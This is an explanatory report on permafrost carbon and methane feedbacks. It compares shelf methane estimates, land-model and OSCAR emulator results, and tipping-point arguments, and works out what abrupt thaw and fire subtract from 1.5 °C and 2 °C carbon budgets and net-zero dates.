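The shelf does leak methane. Shakhova and colleagues estimated in 2010, from several years of expeditions, that about 8 million tonnes a year reached the air. In 2014 they raised the estimate to 17 million by adding bubbles and releases during storms. Brett Thornton and colleagues crossed the same seas on the Swedish icebreaker *Oden* in the summer of 2014 and calculated about 2.9 million tonnes a year from the difference in methane between water and air. Their direct flux measurements from the ship, published in 2020, also captured bubbles and gave about 3 million. Emissions over a few seeps were intense, but the seeps covered very little area.

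Shakhova's group argues that short summer cruises can miss the strongest seeps and the autumn storms that stir dissolved methane out of the water. This is a reasonable objection to any single cruise, but it applies less well to a 2016 study by Antoine Berchet and colleagues, which used a year of measurements from stations around the Arctic and found that the shelf emitted between 0 and 4.5 million tonnes. Methane released by storms would have reached those stations too. Even the highest estimate, 17 million tonnes, is about 3% of global methane emissions, and it does not show that the present leak is growing.

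The larger dispute is about how quickly hydrates could release methane. Hydrate associated with permafrost is generally stable only about 200 metres or more below the surface, and heat takes about a thousand years to travel that far through sediment. Defenders of the sudden-release hypothesis answer that heat need not travel all the way. Shakhova and colleagues redrilled old borehole sites and reported in 2017 that the top of the frozen layer had sunk by about 14 centimetres a year over three decades. They argue that the permafrost already has holes through which deep gas can escape. In 2021, Julia Steinbach and colleagues traced methane in the outer Laptev Sea to an old, deep reservoir, which gives this argument some support.

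These findings make a continuing and perhaps growing leak plausible, but they do not show that tens of billions of tonnes of methane could escape within a decade. That would require a large store of free gas or hydrate, its rapid breakdown, and enough open channels for the gas to escape, all at the same time.

### Radiocarbon from the last deglaciation

The end of the last ice age provides a natural test of whether warming releases ancient carbon as methane, because the Arctic warmed and the sea flooded the continental shelves. Methane in the air rose steeply, by about half, at the end of a cold spell 11,600 years ago. If the added methane came from ancient carbon in hydrates or permafrost, it should have contained little carbon-14, a radioactive isotope that decays almost entirely within 50,000 years. Methane from living wetlands contains about as much carbon-14 as the air of its time.

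Vasilii Petrenko and colleagues melted about a tonne of Antarctic ice per sample to collect enough methane to measure its carbon-14, and corrected for the carbon-14 that cosmic rays create within the ice. In 2017 they reported, with 95% confidence, that old carbon supplied at most 19% of that abrupt rise in methane. In 2020 Michael Dyonisius, Petrenko and colleagues extended the measurements across the deglaciation and found that old reservoirs emitted less than 19 million tonnes of methane a year. Most of the additional methane came from sources such as wetlands.

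Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the past is a poor guide. Wadhams argued in 2013 that the loss of summer sea ice had exposed the shelf to unprecedented warming. The permafrost there has also had thousands more years to weaken under seawater. Dyonisius and colleagues themselves call the deglaciation only a partial analogue for modern warming.

The ice-core evidence does not test temperatures well above those of the past 10,000 years, so the objection is strongest there. It is weaker for the next few decades, because heat still takes time to reach deep hydrate. Most of the world's hydrate also lies beneath deep ocean, where escaping methane tends to dissolve and feed bacteria before it reaches the surface. The IPCC's 2021 report judged it very unlikely (a probability of up to 10%) that hydrates would detectably shift the climate this century from the path set by emissions.

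## Model estimates of the permafrost feedback

Air measurements show no large release of old carbon so far. But thaw is still at an early stage, and estimates of what it will add by 2100 have to come from models. Modellers report the permafrost carbon feedback as the carbon that thawing ground releases per degree of global warming. The IPCC's 2021 report put the average at 22 PgC per °C by 2100, with a range of 3 to 41. In January 2026 Schädel and colleagues published an estimate that also counts abrupt thaw and fire. It was 63 PgC per °C, nearly three times the IPCC's average.

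### From warm air to lost carbon

A land model is the part of an Earth system model that simulates soil, snow and plants. It divides the land into grid cells, often more than 100 kilometres across, and the ground under each cell into layers. It then repeats four steps:

1. It calculates how much heat enters the ground from the air temperature, the sunlight, and the cover of snow, moss and litter.
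2. It passes the heat down from layer to layer. Water, ice and organic matter conduct heat differently, so the contents of a layer affect the speed, and melting ice takes up part of the heat.
3. It multiplies the carbon in each thawed layer by a decay rate, which is higher in warm soil than in cold. At a rate of 0.5% a year, for example, a layer with 10 kilograms of carbon per square metre would lose 50 grams.
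4. It adds the released carbon to the simulated atmosphere and subtracts what plants take up. The remainder warms the climate, which changes the temperature in the first step.

Errors in simulated soil temperature and thaw depth carry through to estimates of the permafrost feedback. *Advances in Permafrost Representation* (Matthes, Damseaux and colleagues, 2025), a review of the land models used in CMIP6, describes snow as one of the largest sources of uncertainty in simulated soil temperature. Arctic snow often has a dense, wind-packed top over a loose layer that insulates well, and even sophisticated snow models have difficulty reproducing this structure. Water also moves through soil towards the part that is freezing, and in one set of experiments, a model that left out this movement had errors of 10–30% in thaw depth.

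The models reproduce where permafrost exists better than how deeply it thaws. Of 18 CMIP6 models in a 2020 comparison, two thirds simulated permafrost extent to within 15% of the observed range. Fewer than half simulated a realistic active layer depth, which determines how much carbon microbes can reach.

### Why most models left the carbon out

A model can simulate thaw well and still release no permafrost carbon if it doesn't track how much carbon lies at each depth. Most CMIP6 models treat all the soil carbon in a grid cell as one or a few stores without depth, so none of it can stay frozen while the surface thaws. The carbon decays like ordinary soil carbon, and the old frozen stock never builds up.

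Only two of the eleven Earth system models that the IPCC used in 2021 to study carbon feedbacks included permafrost carbon. Those two, the American CESM2 and the Norwegian NorESM2, use the same land model, CLM5. The IPCC therefore had, in effect, one estimate from this kind of model and could not tell how much the estimate would differ under another design.

Schädel, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Earth system models must include permafrost carbon processes*, blame the omission of these processes on a lack of money and data, especially ground-ice maps and measurements from Siberia. They estimate that each model needs several million dollars, and say a typical three-year grant is too short for a young scientist to learn a large model, improve it and publish. They also list errors that would remain after a model gained permafrost carbon. Most models dry out the land after thaw, but melting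 ice often leaves ponds and lakes. Many also predict strong plant growth from extra carbon dioxide, but experiments outside the Arctic suggest that this benefit does not last.

The IPCC therefore had to use separate estimates to account for permafrost in its carbon budgets. According to the same article, these estimates were scaled up from field and laboratory results.

The gap is closing slowly. *Land carbon response to positive, zero, and negative CO2 emissions* (Swann, Koven and colleagues, 2026) compares ten Earth system models, most of them close relatives of the CMIP6 versions. Three of them, CESM2, NorESM2 and GFDL-ESM4, track soil carbon by depth, but this alone doesn't guarantee a realistic stock. GFDL-ESM4 starts with 978 PgC on all the world's land, less than the 1,035 PgC that soil scientists estimate for the top three metres of northern permafrost soils. NorESM2 starts with 3,119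 PgC, and has far more carbon in northern soils than CESM2 even though they share a land model. A model with too little frozen carbon will have too weak a feedback, even if it simulates thaw well.

Two centres have developed permafrost versions for the CMIP7 generation, the models that will inform the next IPCC report:

- In Britain, Mulcahy and Jones (2024), in *UKESM2 development pathway, progress and plans towards CMIP7*, planned to connect permafrost to carbon, nitrogen and wetlands in UKESM2. Test runs of its land model held 863 PgC in permafrost. But the team also prepared an older model, UKESM1.3, as a fallback for the first round of CMIP7 runs, and permafrost carbon is not among the additions they listed for it.
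- In France, Gaillard, Cadule and colleagues (2026), in *IPSL-Perm-LandN*, rebuilt the soil in the model that their institute had used for CMIP6. Carbon in the top three metres of permafrost soils rose twentyfold, to 1,006 PgC.

The French model also simulates the recent past, so its results can be compared with measurements. In the model, the permafrost region took up 0.32 PgC a year in 2005–2014, mostly through the growth of boreal forests. The measurements reviewed by Virkkala and colleagues put the region close to carbon neutral. The model omits fires in the region and carbon loss through rivers. Subtracting the 0.21 PgC a year that fires release leaves an uptake of about 0.11 PgC a year, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

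Neither new version simulates abrupt thaw. Gaillard and colleagues expect to add it later, along with the interaction between fire and permafrost.

### The OSCAR estimate

Schädel and colleagues used OSCAR, an emulator that reproduces gradual thaw as simulated by four land models, and added modules for the missing processes. OSCAR calculates each process from the global temperature instead of mapping it, which makes it fast enough to run thousands of times.

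The abrupt-thaw module follows Merritt Turetsky and colleagues, who published the first estimate for the whole Arctic in 2020. They used satellite images and field records to estimate how fast hillslopes, mineral lowlands and peatlands pass from stable ground to active thaw and then stabilise. They then multiplied the area in each state by the carbon dioxide and methane measured on such land. *A Review of Abrupt Permafrost Thaw* gives the result as 80 ± 19 PgC by 2300 under very high emissions, from processes that could affect about a fifth of the permafrost region. In that scenario, abrupt thaw would add up to 40% to the carbon released by gradual thaw but roughly double the warming effect, because so much of its carbon is released as methane.

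To represent the permafrost feedback in OSCAR, Schädel and colleagues fitted curves relating the thawing area to global temperature. They subtracted the emissions that would have occurred without warming.

The fire module uses an assumed linear relationship between burned area and temperature, with a slope taken from 38 estimates in 12 publications. Each burned square metre releases an average of 2.80 kilograms of below-ground carbon in boreal forest and 1.81 in tundra, based on more than 500 observations. The module also accounts for plant regrowth. A final module adds thaw caused by the loss of insulation, most of which reverses within decades.

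The table gives emissions for 2025–2100 in GtCO2e. SSP1-2.6 is a scenario of strong emissions cuts, and SSP4-6.0 one of weak cuts.

| | SSP1-2.6 | SSP4-6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual thaw alone | 108 ± 94 | 235 ± 197 |
| All processes | 387 ± 167 | 624 ± 278 |
| Share from abrupt thaw | 34% | 30% |
| Share from fire and the thaw it causes | 38% | 33% |

Abrupt thaw and fire together account for 62% to 72% of total permafrost emissions. Total permafrost emissions up to 2050 differ little between scenarios, ranging from 105 to 116 GtCO2e, so cutting human emissions now would reduce permafrost emissions mainly in the second half of the century.

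Schädel and colleagues compare permafrost emissions at the end of the century, 7 to 15 GtCO2e a year, with the 6.2 GtCO2e that the United States emitted in 2023. The comparison makes permafrost emissions look relatively larger because methane is converted differently in the two figures. They use its warming effect between the year of release and 2100, so a tonne released in 2090 counts as about 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. National inventories use the effect over 100 years, which is less than a third as large.

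To estimate carbon budgets, the team ran many paths in which emissions peak and decline, and found the largest total emissions that kept the model below each warming limit. They did this first without permafrost, then with one process after another. The table gives each reduction in the budget in GtCO2.

| Process added | 1.5 °C budget | 2 °C budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual thaw | 37 ± 30 | 83 ± 58 |
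| Abrupt thaw | 35 ± 19 | 72 ± 24 |
| Fire and the thaw it causes | 51 ± 23 | 103 ± 32 |
| All | 124 ± 62 | 258 ± 96 |

These totals are 25 ± 12% of the 1.5 °C budget and 17 ± 7% of the 2 °C budget that OSCAR estimates without permafrost, which are about 500 and 1,500 GtCO2 from 2025. The IPCC's budgets already include an allowance for gradual thaw, so only the contribution of the other processes should be subtracted from them, which is 87 ± 38 GtCO2 for 1.5 °C and 175 ± 47 GtCO2 for 2 °C.

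### How far to trust it

Schädel and colleagues call their results first-order estimates and name several weaknesses. One is that the model simply adds the modules' results together. The gradual-thaw module tracks a pool of carbon rather than an area of land, so the same soil could thaw gradually in one module and abruptly in another. The team thinks this overlap is small, because the gradual-thaw pool of 389 to 691 PgC is smaller than the measured stock and abrupt thaw partly draws on deeper ground. This is plausible but can't be tested with OSCAR.

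The team had few projections of future fires and applied one rate of increase to every region. Lacking a better option, it also assumed that abrupt thaw speeds up in step with gradual thaw. It left out changes in Arctic vegetation. In *What changes for climate targets when permafrost emissions are included?*, a post about the study, the team describes its approach as "transparent and conservative". Some choices are conservative, such as assuming that a fire can set off new abrupt thaw for only one year, but the possible double counting is not.

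The error ranges deserve the most caution. Gradual thaw reduces the 2 °C budget by 83 ± 58 GtCO2 and abrupt thaw reduces it by 72 ± 24 GtCO2, so the range is much narrower for the less understood process. The range for gradual thaw comes from four land models whose results differ. The range for abrupt thaw comes from varying only the settings of a single model design, which used one inventory and one climate model's temperatures. Including other designs would probably have widened the range.

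The estimate of 63 PgC per °C also has a wide spread, with the middle half of the results running from 35 to 73. For gradual thaw alone, the average is 28 and the middle half runs from 10 to 36. OSCAR's gradual thaw is close to the IPCC's estimate, so nearly all of the increase comes from the added processes. If these processes are even half as strong as in OSCAR, the total would be about 45 PgC per °C, above the top of the IPCC's range at 41. That range would then have been too low in the same way as the 2007 sea-level range.

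### Estimates from other models

A study by Goran Georgievski and colleagues is the best comparison because it used a full Earth system model. They ran the German model MPI-ESM to 2300 with and without permafrost carbon, using an algorithm to adjust human emissions until warming settled at a chosen level. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *How Permafrost Thaw Diminishes the Remaining Carbon Budget*, thaw affects about 122 PgC by 2300 if warming reaches 2 °C, and 229 PgC at 3 °C. Roughly three quarters of that carbon reaches the atmosphere.

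The permafrost feedback reduces the 2 °C carbon budget by 13% over the whole period, or by 20% counting only this century. It reduces the 3 °C budget by 11%.

These cuts are close to OSCAR's 17% partly by coincidence, because the German simulations include only gradual thaw. In OSCAR, gradual thaw reduces the 2 °C budget by 5 to 6%, and abrupt thaw and fire account for the rest of the 17%. The two studies therefore differ by a factor of at least two on gradual thaw, the process that models represent best. Part of the difference comes from the choice of land model, since the German model, JSBACH, gives the largest cuts of the four that OSCAR emulates. If the German result for gradual thaw is right and abrupt thaw and fire add to it, the true reduction is larger than either study found.

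The estimated carbon release also depends on the period considered. Three quarters of 122 PgC is about 92 PgC, or 46 PgC per degree at 2 °C of warming. At 3 °C the figure is 57 PgC per degree. Both are more than twice the IPCC's per-degree figure for 2100, as one would expect if thawed soil keeps decaying for centuries.

Most models also omit soil carbon more than three metres deep. Xi, Ciais and colleagues (2026), in *Net release of CO2 from thawing permafrost soil carbon*, added it to the land model ORCHIDEE-MICT by simulating how Yedoma and northern peatlands built up. Including the deep carbon lowered the net carbon uptake of northern lands between 1900 and 2100 by 47 to 74 PgC, depending on the scenario. By the usual relation between emissions and warming, that corresponds to 0.08 to 0.12 °C of additional warming. Under high emissions, northern soils changed from a sink to a source of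 32 PgC.

The change occurred because the active layer deepened faster after mid-century and reached old carbon, above all in Yedoma, and because the model keeps more easily decomposed carbon in colder soils. Field data support this pattern, but many CMIP models assume the opposite. OSCAR's gradual thaw is based on four models, including an earlier version of ORCHIDEE-MICT, which probably biases OSCAR's figure low.

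Xi and colleagues projected that the northern land sink would become a carbon source only under high-emission pathways, but news coverage dropped this condition. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *How a new permafrost climate model fits a dangerous pattern*, wrote that the sink "will become a carbon source in the 2050s". Susan Natali, who took part in the OSCAR study but not in Xi and colleagues' study, told Scientific American (*Earth’s permafrost could soon release hidden ‘deep carbon,’ supercharging warming*) that the latter helps close an important gap in the models used for climate policy.

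A study of lower emissions used the British land model JULES, which simulates permafrost, vegetation and fire together. ICCI's *Permafrost Thaw Could Cause Northern High Latitudes to Become a Net Carbon* reports that at 2 °C of warming, permafrost emissions raise the risk of the far north becoming a net carbon source by more than 50%. Without the starting risk, it is hard to tell from that figure how likely the change is.

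### What the feedback adds to warming

A feedback in PgC per °C becomes an amount of warming through TCRE. The IPCC's best estimate, as Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025), in *flat10MIP*, cite it, is 1.65 °C per 1,000 PgC, or 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2. For the OSCAR result:

63 PgC × 3.67 = 231 GtCO2

231 GtCO2 × 0.45 °C / 1,000 GtCO2 = 0.10 °C

Each degree of warming thus releases enough carbon dioxide to cause another 0.10 °C by 2100, and that extra warming releases a little more. The feedback factor f is 0.10, and 1/(1 − f) gives a multiplier of about 1.12. The calculation does not add the effects of water vapour, clouds and ice separately, because TCRE already includes them.

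| Estimate | PgC per °C | Extra warming per °C | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC 2021, bottom of range | 3 | 0.005 °C | 1.005 |
| IPCC 2021, average | 22 | 0.04 °C | 1.04 |
| IPCC 2021, top of range | 41 | 0.07 °C | 1.07 |
| OSCAR, gradual thaw | 28 | 0.05 °C | 1.05 |
| OSCAR, all processes, 25th percentile | 35 | 0.06 °C | 1.06 |
| OSCAR, all processes, average | 63 | 0.10 °C | 1.12 |
| OSCAR, all processes, 75th percentile | 73 | 0.12 °C | 1.14 |

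Across the likely TCRE range of 1.0 to 2.3 °C per 1,000 PgC, the OSCAR average gives multipliers from 1.07 to 1.17.

If emissions would warm the world from 1.37 °C to 2 °C without any permafrost release, the IPCC's average feedback would raise the result to about 2.02 °C, and OSCAR's to about 2.07 °C. Uncertainty in the transient climate response has a larger effect. Its 90% range extends about a third above and below the best estimate, so the same emissions could warm the world to between 1.8 and 2.2 °C. Permafrost raises the centre and upper end of that range by a few hundredths of a degree.

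The example slightly overstates the effect for the coming decades, because the feedback figures describe releases by 2100 and thawed soil takes decades to decay. If warming reached 2 °C around 2050, part of the effect would still be to come.

The calculation leaves out methane because the 63 PgC counts only carbon dioxide. In the OSCAR runs, methane accounts for 75–88% of the warming effect of abrupt thaw, and abrupt thaw accounts for 30–34% of all emissions in carbon dioxide equivalent. Methane from abrupt thaw is therefore about 23–30% of the total. If the extra warming grows in proportion, the 0.10 °C becomes 0.14 or 0.15 °C, and the multiplier becomes 1.16 to 1.18. The conversion is rough because warming from methane depends on the current rate of release, not the running total. For gradual thaw, methane adds about a fifth, which would raise the IPCC's average multiplier from 1.04 to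 1.05.

### Is there a permafrost tipping point?

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change sustains itself, even if the warming that caused it stops. In a 2022 review in *Science*, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues classed gradual permafrost thaw as a feedback without a threshold. They classed abrupt thaw as a regional tipping element that becomes likely at about 1.5 °C of global warming (range 1.0 to 2.3 °C). Their third category is collapse, in which large areas of Yedoma dry out and heat from microbes speeds up the thaw. They estimated its threshold at about 4 °C (range 3 to 6 °C).

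Jan Nitzbon and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024 that permafrost thaw has no global threshold. They accept that thaw can sustain itself in particular places, and that the loss of ground ice there is irreversible. But these places reach their thresholds at different times, so the total loss across the Arctic rises almost linearly with temperature. They don't find this reassuring, because it means there is no safe level of warming below which the losses stay negligible.

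Models support the idea of local thresholds. *State transitions in land-vegetation systems emerge at Paris Agreement warming levels* (2026) searched CMIP6 simulations for places where the land changes state, and found that frozen ground generally thaws when the local annual average air temperature nears 0 °C and more than about five months a year are above freezing. Average temperatures vary widely across the permafrost region. If they were spread evenly between −10 and 0 °C, each degree of local warming would bring another tenth of the land to the threshold, so the total thawed area would increase linearly with warming even though each place had a threshold.

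The gain calculation supports the same conclusion. Thaw could sustain itself through global temperature only if f reached 1, which would require a release of about 600 PgC per °C of warming within decades. That is more than half of all the carbon in the top three metres of northern permafrost soils. Even OSCAR's 75th percentile is about an eighth of the required release.

The argument does not cover the collapse that Armstrong McKay and colleagues describe, in which the heat comes from the soil and not from the global climate. The large models lack this process, so their smooth response is no evidence against it. OSCAR is even weaker evidence, because Schädel and colleagues assumed that fire increases linearly with temperature and that abrupt thaw follows gradual thaw. The German simulations also show some steepening, since the first two degrees of warming thaw 122 PgC, or 61 per degree,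 and the third thaws another 107. A collapse above 3 °C therefore remains possible but poorly supported, and below 2 °C the case for many local thresholds is much stronger than the case for a collapse.

Permafrost can still affect tipping points elsewhere in the climate system by adding to warming. Klein, in *Permafrost Carbon-Climate Feedback Increases Earth System Tipping Risks*, summarises a study in which the feedback raised the probability of crossing at least one tipping point by up to 50% and brought some crossings forward by hundreds of years. The effect was strongest for the West Antarctic ice sheet and the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north.

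## How feedbacks change carbon budgets and net-zero dates

Carbon dioxide from thawing permafrost uses up part of the remaining carbon budget, so people can emit less and must reach net zero sooner. For the 2 °C limit, the permafrost estimates make the net-zero date about six to ten years earlier. Emissions of other gases could move the date by as much in either direction, and it also depends on how much risk of passing 2 °C governments accept.

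### The budget formula

Rogelj, Forster and colleagues, in *A framework to estimate and track remaining carbon budgets* (2019), split the budget into separate terms, and the IPCC used their method in its 2021 report:

budget = (limit − warming so far − warming from other gases − zero emissions commitment) / TCRE − feedbacks − recent emissions

Five of the terms are scientific estimates:

- Warming so far is the human-caused warming averaged over the latest decade.
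- Warming from other gases is what methane, nitrous oxide and aerosols will add between that decade and net zero. It is positive mainly because cutting fossil fuels also removes aerosols that cool the planet.
- The zero emissions commitment has a central estimate of zero.
- TCRE converts the remaining degrees into tonnes.
- Feedbacks are the carbon that natural systems will release and that TCRE does not cover, such as carbon from permafrost.

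The last item, recent emissions, is an accounting correction. A ten-year average describes the middle of the decade, so the calculation has to subtract the carbon dioxide people have emitted since then.

In their June 2026 estimate for 1.5 °C, Forster and colleagues put warming so far at 1.24 °C, warming from other gases at 0.10 °C and TCRE at 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2:

1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C

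0.16 / 0.45 × 1,000 = about 360 GtCO2 from the middle of 2016–2025

The calculation then subtracts 213 GtCO2 for emissions up to the end of 2025 and 7 GtCO2 for feedbacks. The printed inputs leave a little under 140 GtCO2, but the published budget is 130 GtCO2. The difference is probably due to rounding, because each hundredth of a degree of warming corresponds to 22 GtCO2, or half a year's emissions.

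The 7 GtCO2 for feedbacks is small because the formula counts only feedbacks from future warming. *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* (Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues, 2023) gives the term as 26 ± 97 GtCO2 per degree. Multiplying the central estimate by the 0.26 °C between 1.24 and 1.5 °C gives 7 GtCO2, and the same calculation for 2 °C gives about 20 GtCO2.

This term is a net figure. The IPCC's average for permafrost alone, 22 PgC per degree, equals about 81 GtCO2, so other feedbacks in the term must offset most of it. The term also makes no separate allowance for ground that past warming has already begun to thaw, although that ground will go on releasing carbon for decades. Schädel and colleagues attribute an extra 87 GtCO2 for 1.5 °C and 175 GtCO2 for 2 °C to abrupt thaw and fire, many times the term's allowances of 7 and 20 GtCO2.

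Lamboll and colleagues also found that switching on the permafrost module in MAGICC, one of their two emulators, lowered the 1.5 °C budget by 3 GtCO2. MAGICC supplies only the warming from gases other than carbon dioxide in this calculation, so the test does not measure how much carbon dioxide permafrost adds.

### Why the November estimate is 150

In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project put the 1.5 °C budget at 150 GtCO2, higher than the June estimate despite another half year of emissions. The project's method probably explains the difference. A year earlier, the project averaged the IPCC's 2021 budget and the latest estimate from Forster's team, each updated for later emissions. Those were 250 and 90 GtCO2, which gave the 170 GtCO2 published for the start of 2026.

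If the project kept this method, its November budget would be about 150 GtCO2 from January 2027. Subtracting the 43.3 GtCO2 emitted in 2026 lowers the IPCC figure from 250 to about 207 and the June figure from 130 to about 87, and the average of the two is 147. The November budget would then be about 60 GtCO2 higher than the June figure for the same date. The June figure is more up to date, because the IPCC half of the average predates a revision of aerosol cooling.

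Estimates of the remaining carbon budget can also stay the same while emissions continue. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), the remaining budget for 1.5 °C was 130 GtCO2 in both 2025 and 2026, although the world emitted about 42 GtCO2 in between. Estimated human-caused warming had risen by less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. A revision of 0.02 °C in estimated warming is enough to offset that much CO2.

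### What "50% likelihood" covers

Forster and colleagues give budgets for several probabilities of staying below each limit. The table shows GtCO2 from the start of 2026.

| Warming limit | 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 130 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 1.7 °C | 500 | 390 | 300 | 250 |
| 2 °C | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 600 |

Because the probabilities reflect only the uncertainty in TCRE, each column corresponds to one TCRE value. The 83% column, for example, corresponds to a value near 0.63 °C per 1,000 GtCO2, the top of the IPCC's likely range. At that value, a further 0.16 °C of warming allows about 250 GtCO2 of emissions from the middle of the decade, and subtracting 220 GtCO2 leaves roughly 30.

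Which column to use is partly a policy choice. Lamboll and colleagues note that analysts generally interpret the Paris Agreement to mean a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C and a 66–90% chance of staying below 2 °C. The 2 °C budget for a 90% chance is little more than half the budget for a 50% chance.

Forster and colleagues omit uncertainties in the zero emissions commitment, feedbacks and the effect of other gases. They say that including these would make the budgets negative for a high probability of staying within low warming limits. A negative budget means that warming would pass the limit even if carbon dioxide emissions stopped today.

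Leaving out sources of uncertainty hardly changes the middle estimate of the carbon budget, but it makes the cautious one look much safer than it is. Lamboll and colleagues randomly drew 10 million combinations of TCRE, zero emissions commitment and feedbacks. They found a budget from January 2023 of 1,220 GtCO2 for a 50% chance of staying below 2 °C, and 500 for a 90% chance. Subtracting three years of emissions leaves about 1,090 and 370. The first is close to the 1,050 in the table, but the second is 230 below the table's 600.

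The uncertainty from gases other than CO2 is different because much of it depends on what people do. The published budgets assume that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about 50%, nitrous oxide by 20% and sulphur dioxide by 80%. Larger or smaller cuts change the budget by around 200 GtCO2 either way. Lamboll and colleagues found that these gases add 0.13 °C of warming in scenarios that meet 1.5 °C and 0.30 °C in scenarios that reach 2.5 °C, a difference equivalent to more than 350 GtCO2. When they calculated the 1.5 °C budget separately for each model and set of social assumptions, the results ranged from 80 to 490 GtCO2.

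Part of this warming will remain even with strong policies, since nobody has found a way to eliminate methane and nitrous oxide from farming. Natural methane from wetlands could add to it. The projected growth in wetland emissions by 2050 would eventually cause about 0.04–0.08 °C of warming, equivalent to 90–180 GtCO2. The carbon budget's feedback term may already include some of that, but the whole term is only about 20 GtCO2 at 2 °C.

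### Why the 1.5 °C budget has fallen since 2021

In 2021 the IPCC put the 1.5 °C budget at 500 GtCO2 from the start of 2020. Forster and colleagues attribute the fall of about 370 GtCO2 to four causes:

- People emitted about 250 GtCO2 between 2020 and 2025.
- Updated models gave aerosols a stronger cooling effect. Cleaner air will therefore uncover more warming, which took off about 100.
- A newer collection of scenarios took off about 10.
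- The recent heat raised the estimate of warming so far, which took off a few tens.

Emissions account for about two thirds of the fall in the carbon budget, and revisions to the science account for the rest. The aerosol revision alone cut the budget by more than two years' worth of emissions.

In Lamboll and colleagues' earlier accounting, updating the MAGICC emulator cut the 1.5 °C budget by 112 GtCO2, but adding a second emulator, FaIR, raised it by 59 GtCO2. Because this budget is so small, the choice of emulators makes a large difference. The 2 °C budget was steadier, falling from 1,347 to 1,220 GtCO2. Recent emissions explain all but 10 GtCO2 of that drop, because the changes in method nearly cancelled out.

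None of these revisions came from permafrost. Subtracting the 87 GtCO2 for abrupt thaw and fire from the current 1.5 °C budget would leave about 43 GtCO2, or one year of emissions.

### From budgets to dates

If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, the total is the area of a triangle, half of current emissions multiplied by the number of years. Rearranged, this gives

years left = 2 × budget / current emissions

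Schädel and colleagues compared their results with a carbon budget of 1,155 GtCO2 from the start of 2025, which gives a 50% chance of limiting warming to 2 °C. If emissions fall in a straight line from 42 GtCO2 a year, staying within that budget means reaching net zero in 55 years, in 2080. Subtracting 175 GtCO2 for abrupt thaw and fire leaves 980 GtCO2, which shortens the time to about 47 years and moves the date to around 2072.

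The June 2026 budget of 1,050 GtCO2 allows 50 years from the start of 2026, or about 42 years after the same subtraction. The table shows the formula's results for the other probabilities.

| Chance of staying below 2 °C | Budget (GtCO2) | Net-zero year | Net-zero year after subtracting 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,050 | 2076 | 2068 |
| 67% | 860 | 2067 | 2059 |
| 83% | 690 | 2059 | 2051 |
| 90% | 600 | 2055 | 2046 |

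For 1.5 °C, the same calculation gives a net-zero date of 2032, or 2028 after subtracting 87 GtCO2. For 1.7 °C, it gives 2050. Reaching net zero by 2050 therefore gives roughly an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7 °C, or a more than 80% chance of limiting it to 2 °C once emissions from abrupt thaw and fire are included.

Subtracting 175 GtCO2 from the carbon budget brings every net-zero date forward by about eight years, or six to eleven years given the study's error of ±47 GtCO2. Other gases could change the budget by ±200 GtCO2, which moves the date by 9.5 years in either direction, so what countries do about methane matters about as much as abrupt thaw and fire. Choosing a 90% rather than a 50% chance of staying within the temperature limit has a larger effect than either, bringing the date forward by about 21 years.

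Combining the two studies is only illustrative. The 175 GtCO2 comes from the OSCAR emulator, whose 2 °C budget without permafrost is about 1,500 GtCO2, much larger than the budget in the table. Schädel and colleagues also report the average of their model runs, whereas the IPCC and Forster's team report probabilities. If the cut were proportional to the budget, it would be about 12%, or 130 GtCO2, and the net-zero date would be six years earlier. In the German Earth system model, gradual thaw alone cut the 2 °C budget by 20% this century. The same percentage of 1,050 GtCO2 is 210 GtCO2, which would make the date ten years earlier.

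The net-zero date also moves one year earlier for each year that emissions stay level. A year at today's rate uses 42 GtCO2 of the budget, which shortens the time available to reach zero by two years, but the decline also starts a year later. Revised data can move the date earlier too. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest accounts raised past fossil emissions by about 0.3 GtCO2 a year, largely because cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than researchers had thought. With 2026 emissions of 43.3 GtCO2 and a start in January 2027, the net-zero date for a 50% chance of staying below 2 °C moves from 2076 to 2073.

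### The odds if the world reaches net zero in 2050

The calculation can also start from a net-zero date and estimate the chance of staying below 2 °C. A straight-line fall to zero in 2050 emits about 525 GtCO2, and a path that stays level until 2040 emits about 840 GtCO2. The chances below are interpolated from the published 2 °C budgets and rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Assumption | Straight line to 2050 | Level until 2040, zero in 2050 |
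|---|---|---|
| Published budgets | Over 90% | 70% |
| Abrupt thaw and fire subtract 175 GtCO2 | 80% | 55% |
| Other gases subtract 200 GtCO2 | 80% | 50% |
| Both | 65% | 40% |

Both paths would let governments say that they had reached net zero by 2050. Staying below 2 °C remains more likely than not on the straight line even after both subtractions, but not on the delayed path. Permafrost would contribute to that failure but would not be its main cause, because the delay adds 315 GtCO2, which is more than either subtraction.

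The top left figure understates the uncertainty because it accounts only for that in TCRE. With the broader uncertainties of Lamboll and colleagues, brought forward to 2026, the straight line has about an 80% chance of staying below 2 °C without extra permafrost emissions and about 70% with them. Their 2023 conversion of budgets into dates gave a similar result, with net zero around 2050 for a 90% chance of staying below 2 °C and around 2070 for a 66% chance.

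### Most of the permafrost carbon arrives after 2050

According to Schädel and colleagues, more than 65% of the modelled permafrost and fire emissions between 2025 and 2100 occur after 2050, even under SSP1-2.6, the scenario with strong emissions cuts. Before 2050, these emissions average about 4 GtCO2e a year, roughly a tenth of current human CO2 emissions.

The effect on near-term targets is correspondingly small. If emissions fell in a straight line to net zero in 2076, they would be 10% below today's level at the end of 2030 and 20% below at the end of 2035. With net zero in 2068, the cuts would be 12% and 24%. The gap between the targets governments have set and those they need is far larger. Carbon Brief reports that, according to the UN Environment Programme, greenhouse gas emissions must fall by 18% by 2030 to keep overshoot of 1.5 °C as low as achievable, while current pledges would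 cut them by 5–8%, and that the gap is wider for 2035.

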